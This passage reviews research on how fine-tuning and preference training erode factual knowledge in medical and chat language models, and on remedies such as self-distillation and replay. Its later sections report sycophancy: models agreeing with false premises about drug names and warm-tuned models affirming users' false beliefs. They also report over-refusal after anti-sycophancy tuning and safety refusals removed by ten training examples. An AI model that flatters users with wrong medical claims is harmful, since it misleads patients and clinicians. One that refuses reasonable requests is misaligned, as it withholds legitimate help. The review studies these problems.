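In *To Adapt or not to Adapt*, Domingo-Aldama, De La Iglesia and colleagues (2026) told models to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter. If a model added anything else, even a full stop, they counted the answer as wrong. Llama 3 used the required format 85.90% of the time. All of its medical variants used it much less often, and some never did. Mistral and its medical variant rarely used it.

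Format failures like these can be mistaken for lost knowledge, but they do not always mean that medical training damaged the model. OpenBioLLM-8B, one of the medical variants, never received Meta's instruction tuning, so medical training could not have erased it.

Llama 3.1 and its medical variants all kept to the format. The variants include Marmoka, a set of models that Domingo-Aldama and colleagues built from Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained Marmoka on medical text, about 26 billion words in English or 1 billion in Spanish. To prevent forgetting, they mixed in general instructions, 1.4 million in English and 310,000 in Spanish. They also merged some of the models with one trained on medical instructions. The table shows Llama 3.1's accuracy in per cent and how many points higher or lower Marmoka scored.

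| Test | Llama 3.1 | Marmoka | Marmoka merged with the medical-instruction model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, medical subjects (English) | 72.90 | +0.39 | +0.62 |
| PubMedQA (English) | 81.40 | −0.80 | −0.20 |
| MedQA (English) | 60.42 | +0.92 | +1.99 |
| CareQA (English) | 65.93 | +1.57 | +2.12 |
| Casimedicos (Spanish) | 50.80 | +4.40 | +4.40 |
| CareQA (Spanish) | 58.58 | +2.29 | +4.70 |

The gains in English are small and inconsistent. The gains in Spanish are larger, and the result on CareQA, a set of questions from Spanish healthcare exams, is more reliable than the one on Casimedicos because CareQA has about 5,600 questions and Casimedicos has 125. Llama 3.1 probably started with less medical knowledge in Spanish, so the extra text could add more.

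Marmoka did worse than Llama 3.1 when "None of the others" replaced the correct option. On the English version of CareQA, Llama 3.1 fell to 34.75%, and Marmoka scored about 5 points lower. Domingo-Aldama and colleagues suspect that this is because Llama 3.1 tends to choose "None of the others", though the wrong options may instead have affected Marmoka more.

It is also unclear whether the general instructions preserved Marmoka's ability to follow the format, because Domingo-Aldama and colleagues did not train a version without them, and the other medical variants of Llama 3.1 followed the format too. On a harder task, the merged Spanish model often dropped the answer options from a question it was summarising, despite an instruction in the prompt to keep them.

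### How the order of training limits the comparison

When medical pretraining comes before chat tuning, as in Me-LLaMA, the pretrained model has the medical knowledge but can barely answer questions until it is chat-tuned. Chat tuning makes its answers readable but may also erase facts, and the more readable answers can hide that loss. Including solved examples in the prompt would make it fairer to compare the model before and after chat tuning.

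Starting from a model that can already converse avoids this problem. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, trained three instruction-tuned models on German medical text, then merged each with its parent, blending their weights to restore the ability to follow instructions. They tested the parent, trained and merged models on the same German medical questions. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

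| Model | Instruction-tuned parent | After medical pretraining | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 49.73 | 56.34 | 56.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.08 | 64.91 | 65.28 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 71.94 | 73.51 | 74.94 |

On average, the gains from medical pretraining survived merging. This is the most encouraging result for combining medical knowledge with a usable assistant, but merging is not chat tuning, and there may have been individual losses despite the average gains. Longer answers also had problems that the exam scores didn't reflect. The merged Mistral-7B mixed languages in 207 of 216 responses, compared with 12 for its parent. The merged 24-billion-parameter model scored 3 points higher than its parent on the exams but lost to it when another model judged their answers to open questions.

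Doll and colleagues left the unmerged models out of those comparisons of open-ended answers, so the results do not show how much merging restored the ability to follow instructions. They describe the best order for instruction tuning and medical pretraining as an open question, on which earlier studies conflict. Mixing medical text and instructions in a single stage, as in Marmoka, makes the effects even harder to separate, because it produces no model trained on only one of them.

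## Why does tuning lose facts, and which training choices limit the loss?

When a developer tunes a model on facts it had not already learned, the new facts can disturb old ones about subjects with similar names. This is the best-supported explanation of why tuning loses facts, though some of the lost answers may still be stored in the weights. The most promising remedies penalise changes in the model's predictions during tuning. Nearly all the evidence comes from experiments on people, places and products, in models much smaller than the best ones available to clinicians, so applying it to medicine is largely inference.

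### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed four main explanations. More than one can be true, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | What happens during tuning | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | Learning a new fact changes weights that also store facts about similar subjects | Facts about similar subjects suffer most |
| Imitation | The sample responses state facts the model lacks, so it learns to answer confidently without knowing | Unknown facts do harm whatever they are about |
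| Limited capacity | The model has no room for new facts unless it overwrites old ones | Losses spread across all subjects and grow with the number of new facts |
| Failed elicitation | The old facts remain in the weights, but the model no longer retrieves them | Brief retraining, or undoing part of the weight change, brings back answers without teaching them again |

### Learning unknown facts

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested the first three explanations against one another. They first measured what their main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, already knew by asking it each question 20 times, each time with three different solved examples in the prompt. They classed a fact as highly known if the model was right every time and as unknown if it was never right. The questions asked for the country a place is in, a capital city,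 or an artwork's language or country of origin. Of 3,530 questions, 46.6% were highly known, 15.8% were unknown, and the rest fell in between.

They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. To measure forgetting, they set aside other highly known facts of the same kinds, which never appeared in the training data.

In the first one or two epochs (passes through the data), the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. It then began to learn the new facts, and held-out accuracy fell by 15 points, to 78%. The fall stopped once the model had learned them. When Kaplan and colleagues trained the model only on facts it had learned before fine-tuning, held-out accuracy ended at 95.8%, so the loss came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself. The same comparison in two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B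 and Qwen2.5-7B, showed a loss of 11 to 12 points.

The model lost more of the facts it had recalled less reliably. Accuracy fell from about 64% to 43% on questions it had answered correctly with some sets of examples but not others. If a medical model recalls rare drug interactions just as unreliably, those facts may be at greater risk than common textbook facts.

Training only on known facts can also cause forgetting. The model knew some facts so weakly that the correct answer was never its first choice in the sorting test. Accuracy on these facts started at roughly 15 to 17%, stayed near 14% after ordinary fine-tuning, and fell to 4 or 5% when the training data contained only highly known facts. Removing every unknown fact from the data may therefore protect what the model knows well but lose some of what it knows only weakly.

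### Similar names cause more forgetting

To find out what makes unknown facts harmful, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model about invented places, pairing each with a real country. Some had names spliced together from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases.

Training on a million invented places lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points when the invented places had name-like identifiers, and by about 4 points when they had random ones. Replacing the countries used as answers with invented names or random labels made little difference, as the name-like places still lowered accuracy by 38 to 41 points.

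The researchers also made intermediate versions by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like name with random pieces. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's internal representation of each name resembled those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means two representations point the same way. The table shows the result of learning 10,000 places of each kind.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost (points) |
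|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Imitation cannot explain this pattern, because all four versions train the model to answer confidently about places that are new to it. Limited capacity might explain some of the small loss from random identifiers, but it cannot explain a loss of 39 points. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical capacity of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, or 3 to 6 billion bits for a model of this size. A million facts that each link an eight-character identifier to a country take up about 40 million bits, roughly 1% of that capacity. Even a full model would therefore have to give up only about 1% of its contents to make room for them.

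### How interference works

Kaplan and colleagues explain interference by treating the model's store of facts as a matrix, W:

W = Σₓ u_f(x) k_xᵀ

score of answer y for subject x = u_yᵀ W k_x

Here k_x is a vector that represents the subject, such as Milan, u_y is a vector that represents a possible answer, and f(x) is the stored answer for that subject. The model gives the answer with the highest score. Training on a new fact, with subject j and answer a, changes the score of answer y for an old subject h by approximately:

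change in score = η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

The learning rate, η, sets the size of each training step, and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects' vectors. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of "Greece" also rises for Milan, because the two names have similar vectors. If that score rises above the score of "Italy", the model has forgotten where Milan is. Training on a random identifier instead of Bergadena produces an equally strong update towards "Greece", but the identifier's vector overlaps less with Milan's, so the score of "Greece" rises less for Milan.

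With many new facts, the risk to an old one grows with the learning rate and with the sum of the squared overlaps:

S = Σⱼ ⟨k_j, k_h⟩²

The risk falls if the correct answer had a large lead to begin with, which fits the heavier loss of insecure facts.

Kaplan and colleagues offer the formula as a way to rank conditions by how much forgetting they cause, not to predict the amount, and it sometimes gets the order wrong. With the similarities in the table as the overlaps, S is about 40 times as large for a million random identifiers as for 10,000 name-like places. Yet the model lost about 4 points with the identifiers and 10.3 with the name-like places. The measured similarity may include something harmless that all names share. The experimental result does not depend on the formula being right.

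Drug names often share an ending, as simvastatin, pravastatin and rosuvastatin do, so teaching a model about a new statin might disturb what it has stored about simvastatin. Kaplan and colleagues did not test medical facts, so this is an inference. A developer could test it by teaching a model about invented drugs, some with names ending in "-statin" and others with random codes for names, and then asking about the real statins.

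### Small models can run out of room

Capacity does matter in some models. Marek and colleagues trained a model with only 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 for each parameter, and then fine-tuned it on Spanish. Any improvement in Spanish made it worse at English. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter still had spare capacity and could improve in Spanish without getting worse at English, as long as the training objective penalised changes to its old predictions.

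The model that ran out of capacity was 250 times smaller than the one in the experiment with invented places. But developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter to keep running costs low, and a hospital might choose such a model for its own computers. A few thousand sample conversations are unlikely to fill a model's remaining capacity. Medical pretraining on billions of tokens is more likely to fill it, but none of these studies tested this.

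### Imitation adds errors of its own

Earlier work attributed the loss more directly to the tuning data. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) tuned base models such as Llama 2 on several instruction sets, including the medical set MedInstruct-52k. They either updated all the weights or used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed. With LoRA, the models mainly learned how to begin a sentence, and the rest followed the base model's predictions. Full fine-tuning changed the predictions throughout the sentence.

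Human experts then traced false or unhelpful phrases in the responses back to the training data. They linked 87% of 1,000 such phrases from fully tuned models to training examples about a similar concept, compared with 13.9% of 500 from LoRA models. In one case, a response about long and short English words drew on a training example about the longest basketball tournament. Drawing on similar examples in this way looks much like interference.

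Ghosh and colleagues also found errors that fit the imitation account better. Models tuned on long, expert responses kept generating text after they had used the relevant facts they had learned, so a response could begin correctly and end with made-up claims. The models made up less when GPT-4 had shortened the training responses. In a clinic, such a model might name the right drug and then make up a dosing detail.

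In GPT-4's ratings of responses to 216 medical instructions, a model tuned with LoRA on 1,000 general examples was more factual than a model fully tuned on the 52,000 medical examples. Because both models were tuned, the comparison does not show how many facts either one lost.

### Which part of the model changes?

A language model contains attention layers, which select the earlier words to draw on, and feed-forward layers, which hold much of its factual knowledge. Researchers disagree about which type of layer causes the loss of facts during tuning.

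Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, attribute the loss to the feed-forward layers. They trained a model with 44 million parameters on biographies of 64,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on new people. Within a few hundred steps, its performance on the original people collapsed, though it had learned very little about the new ones. The model's attention patterns barely changed, and a toy network with no attention layers behaved the same way. Fine-tuning on people the model had already seen did not cause this collapse, which agrees with Kaplan and colleagues' result for known facts.

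In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) attribute the loss of facts to changes in the model's attention. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on unknown facts of one type, such as which university people attended, along with known facts of three other types. Accuracy fell by more than half on facts of the first type that the model had known before training. The model's attention to the person's name in the question also decreased. Adding a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their original values reduced this drop in accuracy.

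However, the penalty also reduced the loss on a separate set of real-world questions, even though attention to the named subject fell further there. So weaker attention cannot be the whole cause.

The damage also spread to other tasks, mainly through shared wording. Dang and colleagues trained the model on unknown facts in one reasoning task and tested it on variants of that task. Performance fell by 16.6% on variants that had similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on variants that had the same meaning but different wording. Medical exam questions tend to follow a few patterns, so tuning on one set could plausibly disturb answers to another, though this is also an inference.

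### How much of the loss is recoverable?

Zucchet and colleagues describe the old facts as corrupted, but they measured only what the model could still predict. Zheng and colleagues saw a similar collapse with similar biographies and found that about 96% of the old answers were still stored, which they call spurious forgetting. In a separate test, ten training examples that changed how a chatbot described itself cut its rate of resisting harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Ten examples of refusals restored the rate to about 99%, though they were almost certainly too few to reteach the model all of its safety training.

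Palit and colleagues propose that, early in tuning, the new facts all push the model's internal representations in the same direction, towards the kind of answer found in the new data. The representations of old facts shift too, so the model favours the new answers even for old questions. The differences between the old facts survive, which is why undoing the shift brings the old answers back. Each new fact also disturbs individual old ones, and this damage builds up more slowly.

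Whether the shift reverses depends on which new facts the model learns. Palit and colleagues taught OLMo 2 1B about invented people whose employers, cities and languages were random. Its recall of old facts fell and then recovered as training continued, though the training data contained none of those facts. The shift applied to every invented person alike, so it could not help the model distinguish between them, and training eventually reversed it. When the researchers taught the model who makes various real products, its recall of old facts did not recover. The kind of product is a clue to the kind of manufacturer, so the shift kept helping the model and training did not reverse it.

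In both cases, subtracting one component of each weight change, as described earlier, restored most of the old facts. A random edit of the same size had no effect. The subtraction also removed some of the new facts, but when the edited and unedited models were equally accurate on new facts, the edited model recalled more old ones.

Medical facts probably behave more like the products than like the invented people, because a drug's name is often a clue to its class, and its class is a clue to its interactions. If so, lost medical facts are unlikely to return with more training. This is also an inference from a single small model.

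Kaplan and colleagues did not test whether the lost facts could be recovered, so part of the 15-point loss they measured may also come from facts the model still stores but no longer produces. They did find that fine-tuning rearranged the model's representations of known places relative to one another, which would not happen if every representation had shifted in the same way.

### Self-distillation

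The most effective remedy in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments for a model that must learn new facts is self-distillation. They train the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learns the question format, and freeze a copy of it as a "teacher". They then train the model on the full data with an added penalty for departing from the teacher's predictions:

L = L_task + λ · L_distill

L_distill = τ² · average over tokens of KL(softmax(z_teacher ÷ τ) ‖ softmax(z_student ÷ τ))

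L_task is the usual next-token loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The z values are the scores each model gives to every possible next token, and softmax turns them into probabilities. The temperature, τ, determines how much the penalty concentrates on the most likely tokens. Kaplan and colleagues used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

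KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P log(P ÷ Q)

Suppose the teacher gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. The divergence is 0 if the student matches these probabilities, and about 0.37 if it gives each word 0.5. The researchers calculated the penalty only on the training examples, yet it also protected facts that were not in those examples.

The table compares self-distillation with methods that limit changes to the weights, each at its best setting. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) limits how much training changes the weights that seem most important for old knowledge.

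| Method | Held-out known facts (%) | New facts learned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| Shrinking all weights slightly at each step | 80.4 | 90.9 |
| Penalty for moving away from earlier weights | 80.9 | 94.9 |
| EWC | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| LoRA | 83.4 | 94.8 |
| Self-distillation | 90.8 | 93.4 |

Self-distillation cut the loss of facts from about 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned almost as much new knowledge. It worked almost as well when the penalty covered only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position, but it did not work when the penalty covered 76 random tokens. The method seems to work by preserving the ranking of plausible answers.

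Self-distillation requires the developer to run the teacher alongside the model throughout training, and a stronger distillation penalty slows the learning of new facts. The penalty also discourages changes to correct and outdated answers alike. If a guideline has changed since pretraining, self-distillation might make it harder to replace the old advice, so a medical developer would need to test whether the model has learned corrections as well as whether it has retained earlier knowledge.

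### The Alpaca test

Real instruction data rarely consist of lists of facts, so Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test with 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses. They measured response quality after the fourth epoch, as the share of 200 responses that a judge model preferred to reference responses. They measured factual accuracy after the fifth epoch, on 229 questions that the model had answered reliably in the sorting test. The second-to-last column gives the change in factual accuracy from the highest score in any run, and the last column gives the change from the run's own starting point.

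| Training | Responses preferred (%) | Facts correct (%) | Change from highest score (points) | Change from start (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 82.0 | – | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5 | 79.5 | −7.4 | −2.6 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3 | 85.2 | −1.7 | +3.1 |
| Attention layers only | 47.2 | 86.0 | −0.9 | +4.3 |

For someone comparing a derivative with its parent, the net loss from the start, 2.6 points, is more useful than the 7.4-point loss from ordinary fine-tuning. The net loss amounts to six questions out of 229, which could easily be chance. Some questions may have changed in each direction, but the researchers published only totals. The 1.8-point difference in response quality between ordinary fine-tuning and self-distillation could also be chance. The Alpaca result agrees with the cleaner experiments but would be weak evidence without them.

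With ordinary fine-tuning, factual accuracy rose to 86.9% after the third epoch but fell to 80.3% after the fourth, when response quality was highest. A developer who chose when to stop training by response quality alone would have missed the drop. Saving the model and testing its factual accuracy after every epoch is a precaution that takes little effort.

### Training fewer of the weights

Training only the attention layers may help if the developer wants to teach a model only how to respond. In the experiment with known and unknown facts, Kaplan and colleagues found that this kept held-out accuracy at 93.1%. The model still learned the question format, but it learned only 1% of the new facts. The method prevents forgetting largely by keeping the model from learning new facts, so it cannot teach a model about a new drug.

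The paper is also inconsistent about this method. An appendix states that training all the attention weights is not enough and that the developer must restrict training to one kind. Yet the results table for the 1.5-billion-parameter model shows that training all of them worked just as well. Anyone using the method on a larger model should check that it works there.

Zheng and colleagues instead froze the model's bottom layers, which process the text first. In their biography experiment, this raised accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while EWC reached only 13%. But freezing layers limits what the model can learn. In a test where Llama 3 8B was trained on a series of factual corrections, freezing one layer after the first batch raised the success rate from 62% to 71%, while freezing six layers throughout lowered it to 51%.

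LoRA limits knowledge loss in some comparisons but not in others. In Ghosh and colleagues' comparison, it changed the model's predictions very little. In the table above, a LoRA model that learned as many new facts as the fully tuned one kept only 5 more points of old knowledge. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a 205-million-parameter model on mathematical text and found that LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. All five of Agha and Anwar's medical models were tuned with LoRA, yet they got many questions wrong that the parent model had answered correctly. Developers therefore shouldn't take the use of LoRA as evidence that a model kept its medical knowledge.

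Merging a tuned model with its parent is no more dependable. In Thede and colleagues' tests, merging and LoRA both reduced drift but also lost some of the benefit of tuning. Harmon and colleagues found that merging did not reliably reduce forgetting, although Doll and colleagues' merged German models kept their average gains.

A lower learning rate also reduces forgetting, but training then takes longer. Marek and colleagues found that once the rate is low enough, lowering it further requires proportionally more steps and brings little extra benefit.

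### Replay

Replay mixes old material into the new training data. It was the most effective remedy in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. Keeping 20% of the old data raised accuracy on the old questions to 77%, and keeping 50% raised it to 81%. Zucchet and colleagues found replay less effective because it helped the model regain old facts but did not prevent the initial collapse.

Most developers of medical models do not have the parent's pretraining data. Marek and colleagues get around this by having the model write its own replay text. They give it only the marker that opens a document, with no instruction, and it produces something like its pretraining data. One of the first samples from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct began with the title of a randomised controlled trial. They then add a penalty to the training loss:

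L_total = L_new + λ · L_replay

The best version of L_replay is the KL divergence between the original and tuned models' predictions on the replay text. It resembles self-distillation but uses old material instead of the new training examples. When the researchers fine-tuned the Llama model to write code for designing computer chips, this penalty almost eliminated the drop in scores on three tests of science and general knowledge.

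The type of penalty matters, since forgetting was worse than with no replay when the researchers used ordinary next-token training on substitute text from another model's pretraining data. They suspect that the model was learning another new body of text. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, an older method that trained the model on its own generated questions and answers reached only 19%, partly because many of the answers were invented.

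Randomly generated text may seldom mention a rare drug interaction, so a model trained with general replay could keep its average scores and still lose facts that matter to patients. Developers could add questions about dangerous interactions to the replay material, though none of these studies tested that.

Dang and colleagues suggest the simpler remedy of ending training with some facts the model already knows. When these known facts made up the last 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same facts in at random worked less well. Ending with known facts also helped with types of fact that were not among them, which suggests that it restored the model's access to what it had stored. The method takes little extra effort, but the developer has to find out which facts the model knows.

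### Training on the model's own outputs

Reinforcement learning trains a model on responses it writes itself. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared this method with instruction tuning in Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one task, such as following instructions or answering general knowledge questions, and measured the average drop in performance on other tasks, including mathematics and safety. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than instruction tuning and generally improved performance on the new task by as much or more.

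Reinforcement learning's advantage came mainly from training on the model's current outputs. Instruction tuning raises the probability of sample responses that the model might never have written, which can lower the probability of any other response. Reinforcement learning mostly shifts probability among responses that the model already gives. In a simplified simulation, this left old knowledge intact only if the model began with separate peaks of probability for old and new behaviour. With a single peak, reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than instruction tuning.

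Training on facts a model doesn't know cannot be the only cause of forgetting, because models also forget when tuned on their own correct answers. Chen and colleagues had each model answer the training questions once before tuning, then tuned it on the answers it got right. It still forgot more than with reinforcement learning, though generating fresh answers at the start of each epoch substantially reduced the forgetting. Agha and Anwar's model B also lost many answers, although it learned mostly from its parent model's own correct reasoning.

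Generating fresh outputs takes more computation, and the developer needs a way to score them, which is easy for exam questions but hard for open-ended advice. The method is also poorly suited to adding knowledge, because if the model never produces a fact, the developer has no correct response to reward.

### Leaving the weights alone

Zucchet and colleagues suggest that damage to old facts helps explain why developers seldom use fine-tuning to add knowledge. Retrieval avoids this trade-off because it does not change the weights. When a guideline changes, the hospital can replace a document instead of retraining the model. But even when the search finds the right page, the model may misread it, and retrieval does not restore anything the vendor's earlier tuning removed.

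Another option is steering, which adjusts the model's intermediate calculations while it writes a response. A developer can switch steering off to get the original model back. Steering might suit changes of tone or format, but it is not a practical way to add thousands of drug facts. It can also change medical answers while it is on.

For a hospital that wants a better conversational style and current drug information, this evidence favours light tuning for the style, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions, and retrieval for the drug information. None of these studies tested that combination on medical questions.

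## Why do readers and standard benchmarks miss the loss?

Tuning changes both how a model writes and which questions it gets right, and readers without the relevant medical knowledge can judge only the writing. A doctor who knows that clarithromycin is dangerous with simvastatin would catch the error if a model's friendly answer approved the combination, but that doctor has little reason to ask. Benchmarks that check answers against a key can also miss the loss, because average scores don't show changes in individual answers and test questions often include clues that are missing in a clinic.

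### What preference training rewards

Many reward models turn raters' choices between responses into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two responses. Suppose that raters who have never heard of the interaction prefer the friendly wrong answer to the curt right one 73% of the time. To match their choices, the reward model has to score the wrong answer 1 point higher, and training then pushes the language model towards it. If raters prefer longer or more confident responses, training pushes the model towards those too.

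Raters can reward accuracy when they recognise it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), RLHF greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. A wrong dosing interval is presumably harder for a rater to spot than a popular falsehood. Automated judges can also miss such errors, and the judge in Thede and colleagues' tests may have favoured longer replies regardless of accuracy.

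### Calibration before and after post-training

Preference training can also change how confident a model is. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Researchers often measure the mismatch with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort N answers into bins by confidence and compute:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

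Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model gives 100 answers with 95% confidence and gets 80 right, its ECE is 0.15. If it gets the same 80 right with 80% confidence, its ECE is 0. Its exam score is 80% either way, so accuracy alone would not reveal the change.

OpenAI recorded the probability that GPT-4 gave to each answer option on part of MMLU. Before post-training, these probabilities generally matched how often the options were correct. After post-training, the match was significantly worse. Like Nori and colleagues' exam results, this comparison covers only one model and doesn't separate the effects of different stages of post-training.

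Later experiments give conflicting results about which training stage harms calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) attributes the harm to instruction tuning, especially long training on synthetic data, and reports that RLHF added little more. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that instruction tuning restored calibration in a small Qwen3 model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. The training data may explain the conflict. The 2023 experiments used Alpaca, whose responses came from another model, while the 2026 training set included the Qwen model's own correct reasoning and questions about whether its answers were right.

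Rewarding agreement does not always make calibration much worse. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B for two passes through the data, rewarding it for agreeing with users. Its expected calibration error rose by only 0.006, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38). Longer training might have had a larger effect.

Some of the damage is easy to repair. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes RLHF models that seemed very badly calibrated until the researchers raised the temperature to 2.5, which spreads probability more evenly across the options. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), both a temperature correction and further fine-tuning improved the calibration of models trained with DPO. But changing the temperature leaves the options in the same order, so if the model no longer ranks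 the correct answer first, a temperature change cannot fix that.

Exam scoring gives developers a reason to keep models confident. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer. On a four-option question, a model that has lost the relevant fact earns 0.25 points on average by guessing blindly and nothing by admitting it doesn't know. Deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer would remove the advantage of guessing.

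### Confidence scores give little warning

Patients and clinicians seldom see a model's probabilities, but they can ask it how sure it is. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure* tested four models on 237 exam questions and had them rate their confidence. In the table, high confidence means a rating of 8 or more.

| Model | Wrong answers | Wrong with high confidence | Errors among all answers (%) | Errors among high-confidence answers (%) |
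|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sider Fusion | 86 | 76 | 36.3 | 34.2 |
| GPT-4o | 71 | 67 | 30.0 | 28.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 32 | 30 | 13.5 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35 | 33 | 14.8 | 14.2 |

Three of the models gave high confidence ratings significantly more often when their answers were right. The difference has little practical use, because a nurse who accepted only the high-confidence answers would have lowered the error rate by about 2 points at most.

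Models were similarly overconfident on other medical tests. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports that models usually rate their confidence between 80 and 100, and that in smaller models it stays high whether or not the answer is right. Rewording the request may not help. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), no prompting strategy consistently improved the calibration of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that answered questions about medical images. Estimating confidence from repeated samples worked better than asking the model, but took more computation.

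None of these tests compared a medical model with the model it was tuned from, so they do not show that tuning caused the overconfidence. But if tuning does remove a fact, readers are unlikely to detect the loss from the model's stated confidence.

### Training a model to sound warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a change of tone alone can reduce accuracy. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations in a warmer tone, with instructions to preserve the meaning and the facts. They then fine-tuned two Llama models, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o on the new responses. All five could already converse, so the study compares chat models with their fine-tuned versions, although the tuning was not medical.

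On 500 MedQA questions, the warm models' error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher than that of the models they were tuned from. Across MedQA and three other tests, which covered general facts, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, the average increase was 7.4 points. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and a worried patient might well do both.

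Two standard tests showed almost none of the loss. The warm models did about as well as the original models on MMLU and school mathematics, except that the smallest Llama model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who ran only these checks would have concluded that only the tone had changed in four of the five models.

To rule out other causes, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than those of their parent models. The warm models gave shorter responses, but their errors were still 7 points higher after adjusting for length. Prompting a model to be warm, without training it, also tended to reduce accuracy, though less consistently. A prompt cannot change the weights, so this result and the stable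 MMLU scores suggest that the warm models still stored many of the facts they got wrong.

The size of the effect in commercial products is uncertain. Ibrahim and colleagues note that developers may use more sophisticated training, and that messages that combine emotion, personal disclosure and a factual question may be rare.

The study defines warmth partly as signalling trustworthiness, and human raters confirmed that the tuned models seemed warmer. The tuning therefore probably made the models seem more trustworthy, even though their answers were less often right. But the raters judged warmth, so their ratings do not show how many of the medical errors a patient or doctor would notice.

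### Agreeing with a false premise

Readers are less likely to notice an error that confirms what they already think. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* gives the example of a patient who fears catching HIV from a door handle. A model that tends to agree with users may reinforce this fear by listing far-fetched ways it could happen, whereas a skilled clinician would challenge it.

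In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured this tendency, known as sycophancy, with 50 pairs of brand and generic drug names. A typical request was to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, although they are the same drug. Earlier work had shown that the five models could match such names almost perfectly. Yet GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama 3 8B complied with 47. Llama 3 70B rejected the most requests, but still only 21.

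The models had the knowledge they needed. When the prompt allowed them to refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 47 of the 50 requests and explained that the two names referred to the same drug. The models would have scored very well on a quiz about drug names, so such a quiz would not have revealed the problem.

Exam scores can also stay almost the same when a model's behavior changes greatly. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 illogical requests paired with refusals. On 100 new requests about cancer drugs, GPT-4o mini went from 12 refusals to 100, and Llama 3 8B from 30 to 99. Yet their scores on ten benchmarks, including questions from all three steps of the American medical licensing exam, barely changed. A harmful change could go undetected in the same way.

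The tuning that reduced sycophancy also made the models more likely to refuse reasonable requests, which the benchmarks did not show either. One tuned model complied with only 15 of 20 such requests and the other with only 12. All five models in the study date from 2023 or 2024, so newer ones may do better. The study included no base models, so it cannot show that preference training caused the sycophancy, although Chen and colleagues suspect that it did.

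### Averages and familiar questions

One question barely affects an exam average, so a model that can no longer correctly answer a question about a fatal drug interaction loses only 0.08 points on MedQA. Gains and losses also cancel out, as they did in most of Agha and Anwar's medical models, whose overall scores stayed stable. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% across a set of exams before RLHF and 74.0% afterwards, but its scores rose on some exams and fell on others.

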